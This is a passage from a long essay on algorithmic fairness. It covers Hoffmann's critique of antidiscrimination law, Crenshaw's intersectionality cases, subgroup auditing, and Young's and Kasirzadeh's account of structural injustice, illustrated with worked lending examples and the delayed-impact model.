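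According to Hoffmann, people who study unfair algorithms similarly search for a biased dataset, a faulty feature or a designer with a blind spot. Many of them accept that nobody intended any harm and say that bias "sneaks in" from the past. Hoffmann replies that they have only replaced the bad actor with bad data or a bad algorithm. They still treat discrimination as a defect with a particular source and ignore whatever they cannot trace to one.

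The comparison with fault is weak, because fairness metrics also expose disparities that nobody intended. In this respect they resemble the rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which Freeman considered the closest the Court had come to the victim's perspective. Duke Power had confined Black workers to the worst-paid of its five departments. In 1965 it dropped that policy but began to require a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for the better jobs, which kept most Black workers out. The Court held that the company had to show these requirements were related to the work, even if it had not meant to discriminate. Under this theory, called disparate impact, an employer must justify a neutral rule that disproportionately excludes a protected group.

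The comparison with causation is stronger. An audit usually covers one tool, and the usual remedy is to change that tool, much as the remedy in *Milliken* stopped at the city limits. Equalizing a bank's error rates does not address the reasons one group has less wealth to borrow against.

The later history of disparate impact also gives Hoffmann some support. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had failed a verbal test four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Constitution without proof of a discriminatory purpose, though disparate impact claims remained available under the employment statute. Selmi's *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006) reviewed the court record and found that the theory had made very little difference outside cases about written employment tests, even though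 it did not require victims to find a culprit.

### Whether software can do better than the courts

Under the disparate impact rules of the 1970s and 1980s, once an employer had justified a policy, the worker had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. This is hard to show for a hiring policy, but a company can search for alternatives to a model by training many versions and comparing them.

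American lenders already do this, because for about 50 years the law has forbidden them to discriminate. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders comply. Everyone who worked for a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. If a model produced a large disparity, many lenders looked for another that performed about as well with less disparity. Most removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of candidates and chose the fairest among those that performed within 1–2% of the original.

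Interviewees said that lenders did this work mainly because regulators inspected them. Financial regulators can examine lenders routinely, whereas the agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints from workers. This complicates Hoffmann's diagnosis, because part of the law's poor record may come from weak enforcement, which inspections could improve without a new understanding of discrimination.

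Other findings fit Hoffmann's account better. Lenders mostly tested for disparities by race and sex, although the law also covers characteristics such as age. One engineer explained that regulators seemed satisfied with this. Business executives could reject a fairer model if they thought it cost too much. One lender considered a model low-risk if its predictions did not widen the gaps in default rates between groups. That test uses past inequality as its baseline, as Freeman accused the courts of doing.

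The interviews describe what lenders do but do not measure how many more people got loans as a result. The practices also may not last. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its main regulation on equal credit, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact.

### Black women in court

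Hoffmann takes her criticism of single-axis thinking from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" for how race, sex and other characteristics combine in people's experience of discrimination. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), Crenshaw examined three employment cases brought by Black women.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five women challenged layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a recession. The court would not let the women combine race and sex in one claim. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It recommended merging the race claim with another lawsuit.

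In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court refused to let a Black woman represent all the company's female workers, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She therefore could not use the figures for women as a whole, who held 1.8% of supervisory jobs in 1976 and 6.6% in 1979. The figures for Black women alone were too small to prove discrimination. The court pointed out that promoting two Black women would have brought their number to the expected level.

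In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women proved extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant. But the court had decided they could not represent Black men, so it gave a remedy only to Black women.

The courts treated Black women as too similar to other workers in the first case and too different in the other two. Crenshaw argues that she can consistently object to both, because Black women sometimes experience discrimination as white women do, sometimes as Black men do, and sometimes in ways specific to Black women. She acknowledges that other courts had recognized claims by Black women as a group.

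Crenshaw also imagines a basement where disadvantaged people stand on each other's shoulders, with those with the most disadvantages at the bottom. People at the top, who have only one disadvantage, can climb out through a hatch by showing that they would already be upstairs "but for" their race or sex, while those beneath them cannot. Hoffmann emphasizes this image because it describes both a hierarchy that the law helps to maintain and a combination of characteristics that the law overlooks.

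### Checking every subgroup

An audit can repeat the mistake that the court made in the General Motors case. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan apply to a lender:

| | Applicants | Wrongly refused | Share wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| White women | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Black men | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| Black women | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The lender wrongly refuses 10% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. It wrongly refuses 11.8% of women and 8.6% of men, a gap an auditor might accept. Neither comparison shows that the rate for Black women is three times the overall rate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that standard fairness methods can leave severe gaps of this kind, and that the gaps grow as more characteristics are combined.

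Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed auditing a very large number of such subgroups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, summarize the requirement in one formula, which must hold for every subgroup G:

α(G) × |m(G) − m| < ε

Here m(G) is the error rate in the subgroup, m is the overall rate, α(G) is the subgroup's share of the population, and ε is the largest result the auditor will tolerate. Kearns and colleagues included α(G) because error rates in small groups are hard to estimate, but weighting by size also lowers the standard for those groups. In the example, Black women are 4% of the applicants and their error rate is 20 percentage points above the overall rate, so the result is 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008. If ε is 0.01, the lender passes. At that ε, a group that makes up less than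 1% of the population has no protection.

The formula can also discourage lenders from collecting data. If Black women made up 6% of the sample and the gap stayed the same, the result would be 0.012, and the lender would fail.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest checking whether a tool works well enough for each group, while allowing for uncertainty. Suppose the lender must approve at least 80% of the people in each group who would repay. It approved 28 of the 40 Black women who would repay, or 70%, but with so few cases the margin of error is about 12 points. An auditor who presumes the tool is adequate until the data prove otherwise would pass it, because the true rate could be as high as 82%, while one who requires proof that it is adequate would fail it. Moore lost partly because the court placed the burden of proof on her and then left her with too few cases to meet it.

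Ordinary audits don't account for this uncertainty. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) finds that they often report noise in small groups as violations and miss real disparities in larger ones. Ferrara's method adjusts the test to the group's size and identifies cases with too little data to detect unfairness.

Hoffmann considers subgroup audits an improvement but denies that they are intersectional in Crenshaw's sense, because they take the categories as given and look for combinations with bad outcomes. Hoffmann wants researchers to study how institutions create these categories and rank the people in them, including how this produces advantages. A subgroup audit of the General Motors layoffs could have shown that Black women lost their jobs at a very high rate, but not that an ordinary seniority rule had this effect because the company had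 earlier refused to hire Black women.

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers that cite work on intersectionality. They found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to improving metrics for subgroups and rarely discussed the social context of their own work. Like Hoffmann, they want researchers to do more than improve these metrics, but they do not reject the metrics outright. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) also finds that most AI research measures disparities across predefined groups. It instead changes one kind of bias in an image generator and tests how other kinds change.

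*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises a different objection, that auditors have no clear point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups. Religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation alone can produce more than a thousand combinations. The historical work that Hoffmann recommends would help auditors decide which to check first. Someone who knew General Motors' hiring record would have had a reason to check Black women before testing hundreds of other combinations.

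### When an error is harder to fix

Hoffmann also criticizes Hardt, Price and Srebro's equalized odds, arguing that equal error rates can still do unequal harm because people with money and free time can contest an error more easily. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one, out of equal numbers who would have repaid. If 60 of the rich applicants and 20 of the poor ones win their appeals, 40 rich applicants and 80 poor ones still have no loan.

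The lender could recalculate its error rates after appeals, so this example does not show that metrics are useless. But the new rates would still leave out what people lost while they waited, and calculating them would not give anyone the means to appeal.

### Harms to dignity

Hoffmann argues that both antidiscrimination law and fairness research focus too narrowly on rights, opportunities and material resources. Designers who leave out wheelchair access, for example, treat one way of moving as normal and exclude many people who could otherwise work or study in the building. Those people may have the same formal rights as everyone else but be unable to use them. Hoffmann draws here on critics of distributive justice, including Iris Marion Young.

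In another example, Safiya Noble showed that Google searches for "black girls" returned explicit and degrading results. Hoffmann writes that lost money can be replaced, but an apology, a small change to the system or even financial compensation means little after an attack on someone's dignity.

Data systems may also influence what people consider normal. If companies treat personal data as a resource they are free to take, people may come to accept this before anyone asks who should share in the profits. Hoffmann objects to treating algorithms as mere tools for distributing goods, because they also help shape the standards by which people judge a distribution.

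Hoffmann cites mass incarceration and the growing racial wealth gap in the United States as evidence that the focus on rights and resources has failed. These examples show that serious injustice persists, but not that this focus was to blame or that conditions would have been no worse without it.

### Whether such harms can be measured

Researchers now use the term representational harm for the kind of harm Noble described. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) defines it as representing some social groups less favourably than others by stereotyping them, demeaning them or failing to recognize that they exist.

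Some of this can be measured. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers asked people how uncomfortable a system's errors made them and how much the errors harmed society. The answers to the two questions were very closely related.

Deciding what to measure is harder. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) found that different tests rely on different definitions, which their designers often leave unstated. A test that detects hostile stereotypes may miss flattering ones. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) describes a dataset whose guidelines rate a demeaning remark as less serious if it targets one person instead of a whole group, though that person might disagree.

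Even a good measure could miss the complaint if it only compares groups, because the complaint does not depend on how other groups are treated. Black girls would have had just as much reason to object if searches for "white girls" had returned equally degrading results. A researcher could count degrading results without comparing groups, so harms to dignity can be measured. Hoffmann's stronger point is that these harms are difficult to repair.

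### What a developer would do differently

Hoffmann does not want to abandon the goods that the law protects. She accepts that a focus on them can help oppressed people and may be part of future solutions, and she says that the limits she describes are not absolute. Her article considers only the United States. It ends with three proposals for researchers:

- study the institutions and social orders that algorithmic systems help to create
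- examine how systems produce advantage as well as disadvantage
- stop treating algorithms as if they only informed decisions about who gets what, and study how they shape social norms

These are plans for research, and Hoffmann says no easy fix in the code or the training data will solve the problems, but the plans have some practical consequences. The lender in the example could use local history to decide which groups to check, and could track errors until after appeals. It could also ask which applicants its model favours and why. If the model favours a long, unbroken career, the lender would have to consider whether this shows that someone will repay, or whether it mainly benefits people who never had to stop work to care for a relative.

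Developers who find that a facial recognition system makes more mistakes on darker faces usually try to collect more varied photographs. In *Terms of inclusion* (2020), Hoffmann describes one such effort, in which low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people and students. The effort might have made the system more accurate for some groups, but it treated the people in the photographs badly. It also left open whether the police or anyone else should use the system. Hoffmann's approach would require developers to consider that question before improving the data, and sometimes to decide against building the system.

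Hoffmann gives no rule for making that decision, or for weighing a loss of dignity against, say, a more accurate medical test. Many developers would lack the authority to act on the decision anyway. One engineer told Black and colleagues that it took a very long time to persuade the fair lending team even to talk to the people building the models. The engineer eventually left the company, partly for that reason.

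## Young and Kasirzadeh: injustice in the social structure around the algorithm

Kasirzadeh relies on Iris Marion Young much more heavily than Hoffmann did. Kasirzadeh argues that when ordinary people can no longer afford to live in a city, it matters very little whether a lending algorithm there satisfies a fairness metric.

### What a social structure is

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, explains structural injustice through an invented case. Sandy, a single mother of two, has to leave her apartment because a developer is converting the building into condominiums. She works in a suburban shopping mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. Apartments near the mall are too expensive, and the waiting time for a housing subsidy is about two years. She uses her savings for the down payment on a car so that she can live farther out, and finds a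 one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes from work. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She no longer has the money, so she may become homeless.

Nobody in the story sets out to harm Sandy, and one rental agent goes out of his way to help her. But Young doesn't regard her situation as bad luck, because a city that leaves housing to the market will predictably have too few decent homes that people like Sandy can afford. She traces the shortage to a social structure, meaning the combined effect of rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings on people's options. It includes the custom of asking for large deposits and past decisions about where to build roads and railways. A renter, a property owner and the head of a zoning board hold different positions in this structure, so they have very different choices.

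Structures last only as long as people keep acting in ways that reproduce them. Many people move to the suburbs because they expect life to be more comfortable there. Better schools and shops follow them, while some city neighbourhoods lose money and become less comfortable. This result matches what people expected, though none of them needs to intend it.

Young calls this structural injustice, in which large groups are under threat of domination or deprivation while others gain options, although most people are only pursuing their own goals within accepted rules. This makes it different from individual wrongdoing, such as a landlord turning Sandy away because of her race, and from unjust state policy, such as a law barring some groups from renting in a neighbourhood. Sandy would still be unable to pay the deposit even if her city got rid of both.

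### Mandy's loan

Kasirzadeh's example closely resembles Young's. Mandy is a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a large technology company is expanding. The company's well-paid employees buy up property, rents rise, and some workers end up sleeping in parks. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and she can't afford to rent anywhere else. She applies for a bank loan, and because of the company's involvement, an algorithm now makes the decision.

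Under public pressure, the company offers residents low-interest loans. Its in-house ethicists recommend an equality of opportunity metric, which requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. This is the half of equalized odds that concerns false negatives. Mandy receives the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has "operationalized social justice in automated decision making".

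Kasirzadeh makes three claims about this loan, each of which needs its own defence: it does not address the cause of Mandy's problem, it will probably make her worse off in the long run, and the company can use the metric to present itself as just.

The loan does nothing to lower rents. It could still matter a great deal to the person who gets it, since Sandy needed only a deposit to have a home. But if apartments are scarce, the shortage would remain even if the loan got Mandy an apartment. Another family might then go without one, and loans to every tenant could push rents up further.

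Kasirzadeh goes too far, though, when she calls the fairness of the loans "largely beside the point". If the bank refused Black tenants who would have repaid while approving similar white tenants, it would add a second injustice to the first, and the metric could reveal it.

Kasirzadeh's criticism of the company's announcement, which she treats as an example of ethics washing, is more convincing. The metric describes who gets loans, but the company presents it as evidence of justice in general. The exaggeration is at fault, because a company that published only its approval rates would be telling the truth. But the announcement is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often real companies do this.

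*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) suggests that the problem goes beyond publicity. The largest technology companies own the most powerful hardware, fund the larger research projects, and have influenced standards for responsible development that poorer organizations struggle to meet. This power allows them to help decide what counts as fair. Balch draws on Erik Olin Wright rather than Young, but he too concludes that adjusting algorithms leaves the power around them in place.

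Mandy's case fits Young's definition less neatly than Sandy's. Kasirzadeh describes the injustice as the sum of many arguably blameless actions, yet she also says its key cause is the company's effect on living conditions. Young distinguishes structural injustice from harm that people can trace to one powerful institution's policies. If the company is mainly at fault, tenants may be able to blame it. The example would fit better if the company did only what growing employers normally do, and the harm also depended on landlords, home buyers and a city council that failed to act.

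### Whether a fair loan can make people worse off

Kasirzadeh expects Mandy to accumulate "a mountain of debt" but offers no data to support this. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, had already studied a similar possibility. They modelled how a bank's lending changes a group's average credit score. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default, while people who are refused a loan keep the same score on average. The change in the group's average is

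Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. The sum runs over all scores.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, it expects a profit only if that chance is above five-sixths, or about 83%.

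Group A has 100 people. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 25 have an 80% chance and 55 have a 40% chance, so 60 of them would repay. Group B is better off and so much larger that the bank won't change its lending there. To satisfy equality of opportunity, the bank must approve the same share of future repayers in group A as it does in group B:

| Share of future repayers approved in group B | Loans in group A | Repaid | Defaulted | Change in group A's average score |
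|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 20 | 18 | 2 | +7 |
| 50% | 35 | 30 | 5 | +10 |
| 80% | 70 | 48 | 22 | +2 |
| 83.3% | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90% | 85 | 54 | 31 | −4 |

Without a fairness requirement, the bank lends only to the 20 safest people. At a rate of 50%, it must also lend to some people with an 80% chance of repaying. The bank expects to lose money on these loans, but the borrowers can expect to gain, so the metric helps group A. At higher rates, the bank has to lend to many people who will probably default. The group's average then rises by less than it would have without the metric, and eventually it falls.

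Lending purely for profit cannot lower the average in this example, because anyone safe enough for the bank can also expect to benefit. Liu and colleagues proved this for any case in which the bank needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does to expect a gain. They consider this assumption reasonable because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only interest. It would fail for a lender that charged fees high enough to profit from borrowers likely to default.

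Demographic parity can also raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, and neither metric always gives the better result. Equality of opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the bank lends to fewer of the group's members overall but already approves a larger share of the group's future repayers. Both metrics can push lending too high when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then gives more weight to profit from the larger group.

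The metrics are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. Without the metrics, the bank would then lend too little to that group, and a requirement to lend more would partly correct the mistake.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that a bank could seek the largest improvement in the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would lend to the 45 people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Group A's average would rise by 12 points, while the bank's expected profit from the group would fall from $8,000 to $3,000. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) describes this proposal as a corrective to applying existing metrics after the fact. The proposal depends on a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers, which a bank may not have.

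These results show that a loan can satisfy the metric and still harm the borrower, but not that this is likely for Mandy. In the model, a borrower who repays is better off, whichever rule led the bank to approve the loan. Mandy's low pay and the size of her loan are reasons to worry that she won't be able to repay. But refusing her might leave her homeless, and the basic model treats a refusal as harmless. Liu and colleagues explain how to add this kind of harm to the model, but a credit score still wouldn't show whether she had somewhere to live.

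### When fairness later pays for itself

*Performative Prediction* (2023) treats this lending model as one case of a wider problem, in which using a predictive model changes the population it makes predictions about. Later work on the problem has found cases where fairness benefits lenders as well as applicants.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapted Liu and colleagues' model so that the lender applies the same policy to the same people again after their scores have changed. They asked when a fairer policy that looks more expensive on past data turns out better once the lender has used it.

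Lending to applicants just below its break-even point costs a lender little at first. If repaying a loan makes these applicants safer borrowers, the lender can recover that cost when they borrow again. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could choose a different policy that improves its finances, fairness or both, and worsens neither.

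This result applies most directly when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also refuse more people in the better-off group. The result then holds only if the lender gains more from one group than it loses from the other, and the worse-off group does not end up ahead. In tests using American credit data for Black and white borrowers, giving fairness only a small weight was again worse than giving it more, at least when the lender counted only the costs and profits of loans it had made.

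If the lender judges its policy by the number of wrong predictions, it can also appear to gain because its applicants are doing worse. Borrowers who default may end up so much worse off that the lender can easily predict they will default again, so it makes fewer mistakes about them.

A fairness metric can mislead in the same way when being refused harms people more than being accepted and then failing. For example, a patient might lose nothing from a treatment that doesn't work but get sicker without treatment. A patient whom the treatment would once have helped may eventually be too ill to benefit, and the refusal will then no longer count as a mistake under the metric. This supports Kasirzadeh's worry that a measure of fairness can improve while people's lives get worse.

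### Injustice before there is an algorithm

In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) apply Young's idea to the whole process of developing AI for health care. They divide it into four stages: choosing a problem, preparing data, building and testing the algorithm, and using and monitoring it. One of their examples is software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Its developers need photographs that specialists have graded, a separate set for testing, and later a clinic whose staff know how to use the software.

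Inequality can affect the first stage, before anyone writes code. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people. The two genetic diseases are similarly severe. Developers also need digital health records, which are more common in rich countries, so they are more likely to work on problems that occur there.

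No audit of the finished software would reveal this kind of injustice. A tool for managing cystic fibrosis might work equally well for Black and white patients while people with sickle cell anaemia have no comparable tool. At the second stage, the data may include too few people from marginalized groups or reflect existing prejudice. The standard developers use as the correct answer may also be biased.

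Lin and Chen say that AI is biased when it combines with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. This definition is broader than the usual one, because even an accurate tool could count as biased if mainly well-off patients benefited from it. Applying it also requires judging which burdens people don't deserve. But their approach is more practical than Kasirzadeh's in one respect, because it identifies particular decisions that research funders, developers and hospitals could change. They also follow Young in thinking that all of these groups share responsibility for AI bias.

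### Responsibility without blame

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm by showing that the person caused it, knowingly and by choice. Young calls this the liability model. She considers it indispensable, but under this model no one is to blame for the housing shortage as a whole. Someone who buys a renovated apartment may know that such purchases drive out poorer tenants, yet nobody can show that this particular purchase made Sandy's landlord sell.

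Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, therefore proposed a social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. Her main example is the clothing trade, in which a single American retailer had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners can say that competition forces them to keep wages low, and shoppers never meet the people who make their clothes. Young's model differs from liability in five ways:

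- Finding one person guilty does not free the others from responsibility.
- It questions the conditions that people treat as normal, whereas liability looks for departures from them.
- It is mainly about what people should do in future.
- People share the responsibility because they cannot separate their own contribution from everyone else's.
- They can fulfil it only by acting together.

Closing one sweatshop would achieve little if two more opened elsewhere, so Young wants people to change the conditions that produce sweatshops. The workers share this responsibility, because they have the most to gain and because inspection schemes that leave them out often fail or even harm them.

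In her 2003 lecture, Young suggested that people decide how much to do by considering their connection to an injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change. The version that Kasirzadeh uses replaces connection with collective ability. Applied to Mandy's city, it might work like this:

| Parameter | Who has more responsibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Those who can influence the process most | The company and the people who choose its metric |
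| Privilege | Those who benefit from the process and can afford to change | Well-paid employees who own homes |
| Interest | Those who have most to gain from change | Mandy and other tenants |
| Collective ability | Groups that can already organize their members | Unions, religious organizations and shareholder groups |

Kasirzadeh asks the people who choose a metric to consider whether it contributes to structural injustice. Companies with enough influence should also reduce the injustices their systems help produce, and should compare an algorithm with other possible remedies. Computer scientists also have responsibilities as citizens, which they cannot meet just by designing a fair algorithm. She sees distributive and structural justice as complementary, so she would keep the metrics.

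### Whether shared responsibility binds anyone

Young considered the objection that her model makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replied that people should give priority to widespread, long-lasting violations of basic rights and to injustices they have more power to influence. But she leaves them considerable freedom to decide what to do. Mandy's company could claim that its fair loans were its contribution, and the model includes no penalty if that contribution is not enough.

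*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model leads us to underestimate how much a group is to blame. Its example is the American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so chose to continue the Iraq war. In the same way, calling Mandy's situation structural might spare the company blame it deserves.

Young could answer that her model still allows for ordinary blame. She says we should blame and punish banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods, and landlords who neglect their buildings. This answer works when someone has clearly done wrong, but it is less helpful if the company only hired people and paid them well.

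Shared responsibility has more force when people use it to win specific rules. Young mentions the usual argument for legal labour standards, that they let a decent employer treat workers better without worrying that a less scrupulous one will undercut it. A city could similarly require every large employer to help pay for new housing. The company would then have the same definite duty as its competitors.

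### What a lender can do about a housing market

Most lenders have far less influence over rents than the company in Kasirzadeh's story. A small credit union might agree that the housing market is unjust but have little ability to change it. Young's emphasis on power allows for this. The credit union could check what happens to its borrowers, stop making loans that usually end in default, and avoid exaggerating what its metric shows. It could also join tenants in pressing the city to build more homes.

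If rents remained high after all this, Kasirzadeh's account would make it hard to call the credit union's algorithm fair. She writes that an algorithm's ethical credibility is "moot" if it does not address the sources of structural injustice. Taken literally, this would mean that almost no lender in an unjust city could be called fair, however carefully it treated its applicants. It seems more reasonable to say that the credit union can make fair decisions in an unfair market, and that the credit union still has some responsibility to help change that market.

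Even a powerful company needs a way to compare remedies. Suppose Mandy's company can afford either cheap loans for 200 tenants this year or new apartments that will house 20 families for decades. The loans would help more people sooner, while the apartments would do more to reduce the housing shortage. Kasirzadeh says researchers should weigh an algorithm against other solutions, but she leaves how to do so to future work.

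Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, offer a possible test, which is whether using an algorithm increases or reduces existing racial stratification. They describe a car insurer that tracks where people drive. Someone with a low-paid job and irregular hours may have to drive through areas with a poor safety record, and so pay more for insurance. Because Black Americans tend to be poorer, more of this cost falls on them. By Kassam and Marino's test, making racial inequality worse counts against the algorithm even if the price accurately matches the risk.

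The test gives a designer a clearer aim than Kasirzadeh does, but applying it requires a forecast of the algorithm's effects. That forecast could easily be wrong, because in Liu and colleagues' model the same metric can help a group at one level of lending and hurt it at another. The test also leaves open whether a lender may treat one applicant badly if its policy reduces inequality overall. Kassam and Marino limit their argument to race in the United States, but Mandy's trouble comes from low pay and high rents, so they would need to extend the test to cover class before it could settle her case.

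## Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach: how past injustice makes an even-handed procedure unfair

A lender could accept everything Kasirzadeh wrote about the housing market and still insist that its own decisions are fair, because it applies one rule to every applicant. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, reject this defence. They argue that in an unjust society, an algorithm can be procedurally unfair even though it applies the same accurate rule to everyone. This joins the procedural critique to the structural one:

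1. A fair procedure must treat like cases alike and different cases differently.
2. If social structures have unjustly held some people back, that affects which cases count as alike.
3. An algorithm designed for accuracy compares people by whatever recorded facts predict the outcome, and the records do not show how far injustice produced those facts.
4. An algorithm left to itself therefore cannot tell which cases are alike, so it cannot meet the requirement in step 1.

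The first premise goes back to Aristotle, and few people dispute it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add that treating like cases differently is arbitrary and upsets legitimate expectations. But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that the premise is incomplete until someone decides which similarities matter. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second premise.

### Four applicants with the same risk

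Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a mortgage company whose algorithm predicts defaults very accurately and gives the same answer to people with the same risk, whatever their race. One applicant is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Two more are a couple who live in a formerly redlined district, where lenders once refused loans because of the residents' race. The district still has underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. The algorithm rejects all three, along with a fourth applicant who is just as likely to default but has faced no such disadvantage.

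Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that the predictions are right, but object that the algorithm treats the four applicants as like cases. Injustice affects both the facts in an application, such as the postcode, and the applicant's real chance of defaulting, so the model can stay accurate for as long as the injustice lasts. If conditions in the district improved, the postcode would stop predicting defaults.

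The lender might reply that it only needs to know who will repay. Hinsch would agree, and would treat any remaining unfairness as a matter of distributive justice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach allow that someone could accept their practical conclusions without classing them all as procedural. The classification still affects whom the single mother can complain to. Her complaint is mainly against her society if the unfairness is distributive, but if it is procedural, she can also complain to the lender about how it handled her application.

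Past injustice does not make her more likely to repay, however, and defaulting could leave her worse off. That injustice is a better reason to offer her a lower interest rate than to lend her more than she can afford.

### When the records are wrong

The argument is easier to accept when the records are inaccurate. In the earlier hypothetical example, 500 of the 1,000 people in each group reoffend, but the police catch only 200 of the 500 in group B. According to the arrest records, the tool flagged 40 people in group B by mistake. Suppose 30 of those 40 did reoffend and the police never found out.

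| | Group A | Group B, by the records | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 | 190 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% | 10/500 = 2% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% | 310/500 = 62% |
| Flags that are right | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Among people who do not actually reoffend, members of group A are ten times as likely to be flagged as people outside it, and among those who do reoffend, they are about twice as likely. An auditor who has only the records would greatly underestimate the first gap and miss the second.

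The figure of 30 is an assumption, but the result hardly depends on it. However many of those 40 people reoffended, group B's actual false positive rate is between 0% and 8%, and its actual false negative rate is between 60% and 68%.

Even a court that cares only about the risk of reoffending should object to this tool, because it treats people with the same conduct differently. Better data would help, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests using arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, because researchers think policing distorts violent-crime arrests less. The mortgage applicants have no such remedy, because their records are already correct.

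### Why common remedies fall short

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that when developers leave race out of a model, a common remedy, other facts will act as proxies for it, sometimes surprising ones. For example, formerly redlined neighbourhoods have more pavement and fewer trees, so they are hotter, and a model could use their average temperature to predict loan defaults.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's main objection to leaving out race is that it makes it harder for officials to see how much race affects the results. They want lenders to use this information to correct for injustice. Most people surveyed by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues thought using race was unfair, but they were judging its use to predict crime and might have answered differently about using it to correct a disadvantage.

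Another remedy writes the maxim into the algorithm. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition that must hold for every two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives x's chances of each outcome, D measures how much two people's chances differ, and d measures how different the people are for the purpose of the decision. If d is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their chances of getting a loan can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

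Somebody has to choose d. If d measures only credit risk, the four mortgage applicants are at distance 0 and must all have the same chance of a loan. A lender could choose a d that also reflects injustice, but the formula sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, so the lender could still satisfy it by rejecting all four. The formula therefore omits the half of the maxim that requires treating different cases differently, which is what Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want for these applicants.

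Comparing smaller groups has a similar limit. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe two similarly placed applicants, Ana, who is Black, and Betty, who is white. A lender refuses both, but the refusal may do Ana more harm because it combines with later decisions about her in other parts of her life. Equal refusal rates for Black and white women would not reveal this extra harm.

### What caution requires

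Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that an official who decides how to treat someone based only on an algorithm's output is guilty of doxastic negligence (carelessness in forming beliefs), even if she happens to be right. In their view, she should find out as much as she can about how injustice has affected the person, and be ready to suspend judgment.

A loan officer who sees that an applicant is "high risk" would therefore have to consider whether she could offer a different rate or put the applicant in touch with social services, whether a refusal would hurt this applicant more than another with the same score, and whether she has biases of her own. If she is reasonably sure that injustice has put the applicant at a disadvantage that matters to a plausible idea of creditworthiness, she should offer a more lenient rate. If she is unsure, she should follow a general rule that gives the applicant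 the benefit of the doubt while she looks for more information. She also has to weigh the value of that information against the applicant's privacy.

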